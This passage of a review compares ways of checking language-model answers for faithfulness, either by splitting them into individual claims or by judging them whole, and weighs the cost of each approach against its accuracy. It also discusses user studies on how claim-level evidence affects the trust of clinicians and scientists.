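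The simple list flagged almost every correct note, because a good note leaves out much of the conversation. Zhang's judges may have rejected so many full answers for a similar reason. Fox and colleagues reduced false alarms by grading each fact's importance in advance and flagging a note only if a critical fact was missing. In a smaller test, this rule caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions. Averaging the same verdicts caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average.

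That smaller test also measured the effect of the list separately from that of the individual verdicts. A judge that gave one overall score reached 0.570 on omissions, or 0.634 with the list of facts in its prompt. With a separate present-or-absent verdict for each fact, the score was 0.786, so the list accounts for about a third of the improvement. Giving the overall judge both the list and more room to reason raised its score only to 0.699.

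Fox and colleagues built their test notes by listing facts from transcripts, which could favour methods that also list facts. As a partial check, a physician who co-wrote the paper reviewed ten notes on which the graded list and the best whole-note judge disagreed. The physician did not know which result came from which method, and agreed with the graded list on all ten.

Splitting the judging criteria doesn't have the same effect as listing facts. G-Eval, which scores a text separately on several general qualities, reached only 0.568 on omissions in Fox and colleagues' test. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that dividing a rubric into parts didn't consistently make models agree more with people. In one test, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human judgements fell from 0.536 with a single overall criterion to 0.167 with several.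 The paper links the drop partly to a strict rule for combining the parts.

### When the error is an added claim

Zhang's TruthfulQA results suggest that splitting the answer should do better when the errors are in the answer itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) tested this with questions about Romanian administrative documents. For each of 100 questions, Gemini wrote one answer with the document and one without it, and two native speakers chose the more faithful answer. Three Gemini models then scored the answers, either directly from 0 to 10 or by the share of supported claims. The table shows how often the models' preferences matched the human choices, and also includes an English dataset.

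| Judge | Romanian, direct score | Romanian, split answer | English, direct score | English, split answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 96% | 85% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 87% | 86% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82% | 84% | 90% | 94% |

Splitting won all six comparisons. It also scored 2 to 13 points higher than a prompt that showed the judge both answers and asked for the better one. However, scoring answers directly from 0 to 10 may produce more ties than scoring them by the share of claims that are supported, and Creanga and Dinu don't say how they counted ties. The test also measures whether a judge can rank a faithful answer above an unfaithful one, which is easier than deciding whether a single answer is fully supported.

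For single answers, splitting can catch more errors but also cause more false alarms. On news summaries, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* found 96% to 100% of the unfaithful summaries, while the same verifier found 52% when it read each summary whole. But precision fell from 83% to between 58% and 64%. The system's other features may have contributed to both changes.

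*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a test of RAGAS, a widely used evaluation library that splits answers into claims, on 20 answers. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, RAGAS found at least one unsupported claim in every answer, including five that the paper's author had judged free of such claims. It agreed with the author on the other 15, but a program that flagged every answer would have done the same. No threshold on RAGAS's score separated the five answers from the other 15. The paper's own judge agreed with the author on 19 of the 20.

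## What does unit-level checking cost, and does it help readers?

False alarms take up a reader's time, and splitting takes computing time because the verifier has to run once per unit. The number of checks grows quickly in the biographies that Min and colleagues collected.

### Counting the checks for one biography

*MiniCheck* uses these biographies, which contain 26 to 41 facts each, to show how many checks are needed. If a verifier compares each fact with five documents separately, one biography needs 130 to 205 checks. Checking the same text sentence by sentence takes 31 to 49.

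| Model that wrote the biography | Sentences | Facts | Checks by sentence | Checks by fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 6.2 | 26.3 | 31 | 132 |
| ChatGPT | 7.9 | 34.7 | 40 | 174 |
| PerplexityAI | 9.8 | 40.8 | 49 | 204 |

Splitting sentences into units requires a little over four times as many checks, plus one call per sentence to do the splitting. A judge that reads the whole biography at once needs only five checks, one per document, or a single check if all the documents fit in one prompt. The verifier that Min and colleagues built puts the retrieved passages into one prompt, so it makes 26 to 41 calls per biography instead of 130 to 205. Checking by sentence in the same way would take 6 to 10 calls.

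*MiniCheck* estimates that splitting multiplies time and cost by two to four on its own test data, where most sentences contain two to four facts. Splitting raised the cost of checking about 13,000 test cases with GPT-4 from $107 to $212, with almost no change in accuracy. The small verifier MiniCheck-FT5 checked the same cases unsplit for $0.24. Even if splitting quadrupled that, verification would cost about $1, plus the cost of running the splitter. The choice of verifier therefore affects cost far more than splitting does.

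Human checkers cost much more than automatic scoring. Min and colleagues paid them about $4 per biography, or 10 to 16 minutes of work at $15 to $25 an hour. At that price per biography, paying people to check the 6,500 biographies that were scored automatically would have cost about $26,000.

### Splitting and checking in a single call

*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to check an average answer, which has 14 sentences and 23 units. In that time, VeriScore makes 14 calls to the splitter, 23 web searches and 23 calls to the verifier.

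Their replacement uses each sentence of the answer as a web search query and joins the results into one text of about 4,000 tokens. A version of Llama 3.1 8B then takes this text and the whole answer and lists the units with a verdict for each. The researchers trained it on about 9,000 answers that VeriScore had split and checked. Training seems to have been necessary, since GPT-4o, a 2024 model, missed 71% of VeriScore's units when given only three worked examples.

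Rajendhran and colleagues report that the new system is 6.6 times faster, but the average time in the paper fell from 104 seconds to 23, a speedup of about 4.5 times. The higher figure may be an average of the speedups on individual answers. Splitting and verification fell from 83 seconds to 9.5, but searching fell only from 21.4 to 13.5 and now takes more than half the total time.

The faster system often disagrees with VeriScore about individual units. It gives the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's units, gives a different verdict on 17.6%, and misses 15%. Its scores for whole answers still correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, and its average scores for 12 language models correlate at 0.94, probably because many of the differences cancel out. The system is therefore better suited to ranking models than to finding individual false statements in an answer.

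Some of the disagreements are VeriScore's mistakes. One answer included the claim that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore rewrote this as "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms" and rejected it, while the new system kept the meaning and accepted the unit.

### Skipping the search for easy units

*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of units that need a search. A language model splits several sentences at a time, or the whole answer, into units and labels each one without consulting sources. If the label is definite and the model gives it a high enough probability, the system accepts the label. Otherwise, the system fetches whole web pages and passes the most relevant extracts to a verifier.

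Suppose an answer has 14 sentences and 23 units, and the model can settle half of the units without a search. A system that splits the whole answer at once then needs one call for splitting, about 12 searches and about 12 calls for verification. That makes about 25 steps, compared with 60 for VeriScore.

*FaStfact* compares its system with older ones on 400 answers, using the same language model throughout. The older systems include FacTool, a 2023 fact-checker, and a version of FActScore that searches the web. Annotators corrected the units and verdicts to produce a reference score, which averaged 0.792. The score combines the share of supported units with a penalty for having too few or too many.

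| System | Tokens per answer | Average score | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaStfact | 5,615 | 0.780 | 0.012 |
| VeriScore | 22,848 | 0.899 | 0.107 |
| FActScore with web search | 7,893 | 0.919 | 0.127 |
| SAFE | 49,622 | 0.960 | 0.168 |
| FacTool | 4,480 | 0.987 | 0.195 |

FaStfact used a quarter of VeriScore's tokens and its average score came closest to the reference, but the comparison probably favours it. The annotators seem to have started from FaStfact's list of units, because the paper reports how many they removed, added and revised. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the average, since FaStfact scored biographies too high (0.677 against a reference of 0.522) and open-ended questions and essays too low (0.774 against 0.889).

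Splitting more text at a time didn't make the list of units worse. The number of units came closest to the annotators' count when the model received at least 28 sentences at once, perhaps because it could detect when a later sentence repeated an earlier one.

However, a system that skips the search and relies on the model's own knowledge judges whether a claim is true rather than whether it is faithful to a source. It also gives readers no passage to open. Skipping the search is therefore unsuitable when an answer has to agree with a particular document.

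### Locating the error

A unit-level check shows which part of an answer fails, and accuracy scores don't measure this benefit. *MiniCheck* acknowledges that its verifiers don't show where in a sentence the error is, and suggests splitting the sentence as one remedy.

A system could keep much of this benefit with fewer checks by splitting only the sentences that fail a first check. If three of the eight sentences in a ChatGPT biography failed, the system would need about 40 checks for the sentences and 66 for the units in those three, a total of 106 instead of 174. But it would never split a sentence that the first check had wrongly accepted.

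Readers can't rely on the presence of an ordinary citation to tell whether a sentence is right. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI had attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

### A trial with 356 clinicians

*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on cancer treatment advice. The system split each recommendation into claims and linked them to guideline documents. In a randomized trial, 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings.

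Atomic fact-checking raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. Average trust rose by almost one standard deviation (an effect size of 0.94). Traditional ways of making the recommendations more transparent had smaller effects, from 0.25 to 0.50. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from splitting the recommendations and how much from the guideline links. Six of the eleven researchers had also worked on *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025), so a replication by another group would be valuable.

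The result is about trust, which helps patients only when the recommendation is right. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are sound and clinicians trust 67. Those 67 could include none of the 20 wrong recommendations or all of them. To test whether clinicians rely on recommendations correctly, a study has to report trust in sound and wrong recommendations separately.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examines ordinary citations. With help from a language model, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer.

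| Physicians' response to the model's advice | No source judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Physicians who thought the cited sources supported an answer were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. This comparison relies on the physicians' own judgements, so it doesn't prove that the citations caused the whole difference. But linking individual claims to sources could also make readers more likely to follow a wrong answer. For example, every claim about a drug may match the guidelines even though the drug is wrong for the patient.

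People trained in AI may still be misled by its bad advice. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors did significantly worse at diagnosis than those who could consult error-free suggestions.

Other evidence on citations is more encouraging. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, sources people could check reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

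### Unit-level and sentence-level evidence compared

Martin-Boyle and colleagues also tested how unit-level evidence affects readers. They had 26 NASA scientists and engineers edit drafts of roughly 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. The participants could ask the model questions about the papers while they edited.

Each participant used two interfaces, in random order. One highlighted sentences in the model's answers and showed the source text for each. The other, PaperTrail, split the answers and the papers into claims and matched the claims in the answers to those in the papers. It also listed relevant claims that appeared in the papers but not in the answers.

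| Measure | Sentence highlights | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | yes |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | no |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | no |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | yes |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | no |

Trust fell in the PaperTrail study but rose among the clinicians. PaperTrail may have lowered trust by drawing attention to problems, since it showed omitted claims on red cards and used a bar to show how much of the relevant material the answer covered. The comparison also differed, because the sentence-level interface used as the baseline already gave participants sources.

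The participants' greater caution didn't lead them to change more of the draft. But the study measured reliance with a similarity score, which tracks how much of the wording changed and doesn't show whether participants corrected errors. Suppose a draft included the unsupported claim that Ada Lindqvist designed the Varrick Bridge. Deleting the claim would barely change the score, while a participant who kept it but reworded everything else would seem to rely on the model much less. The study therefore doesn't establish whether unit-level evidence helps people catch errors.

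A more direct test would plant known errors in answers and attach the same evidence to the whole answer, each sentence or each unit. It would measure how many errors readers caught, how many correct statements they rejected and how long they took.

Slow processing may also have limited PaperTrail's benefit. The system took about 90 seconds on average to process a new question, mostly because it called a language model several times in sequence, although answers to the prewritten questions appeared without delay. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, some because delays had kept them from using the evidence. The remaining participants had about 20 minutes for each task, which left little time to wait for evidence and act on it.
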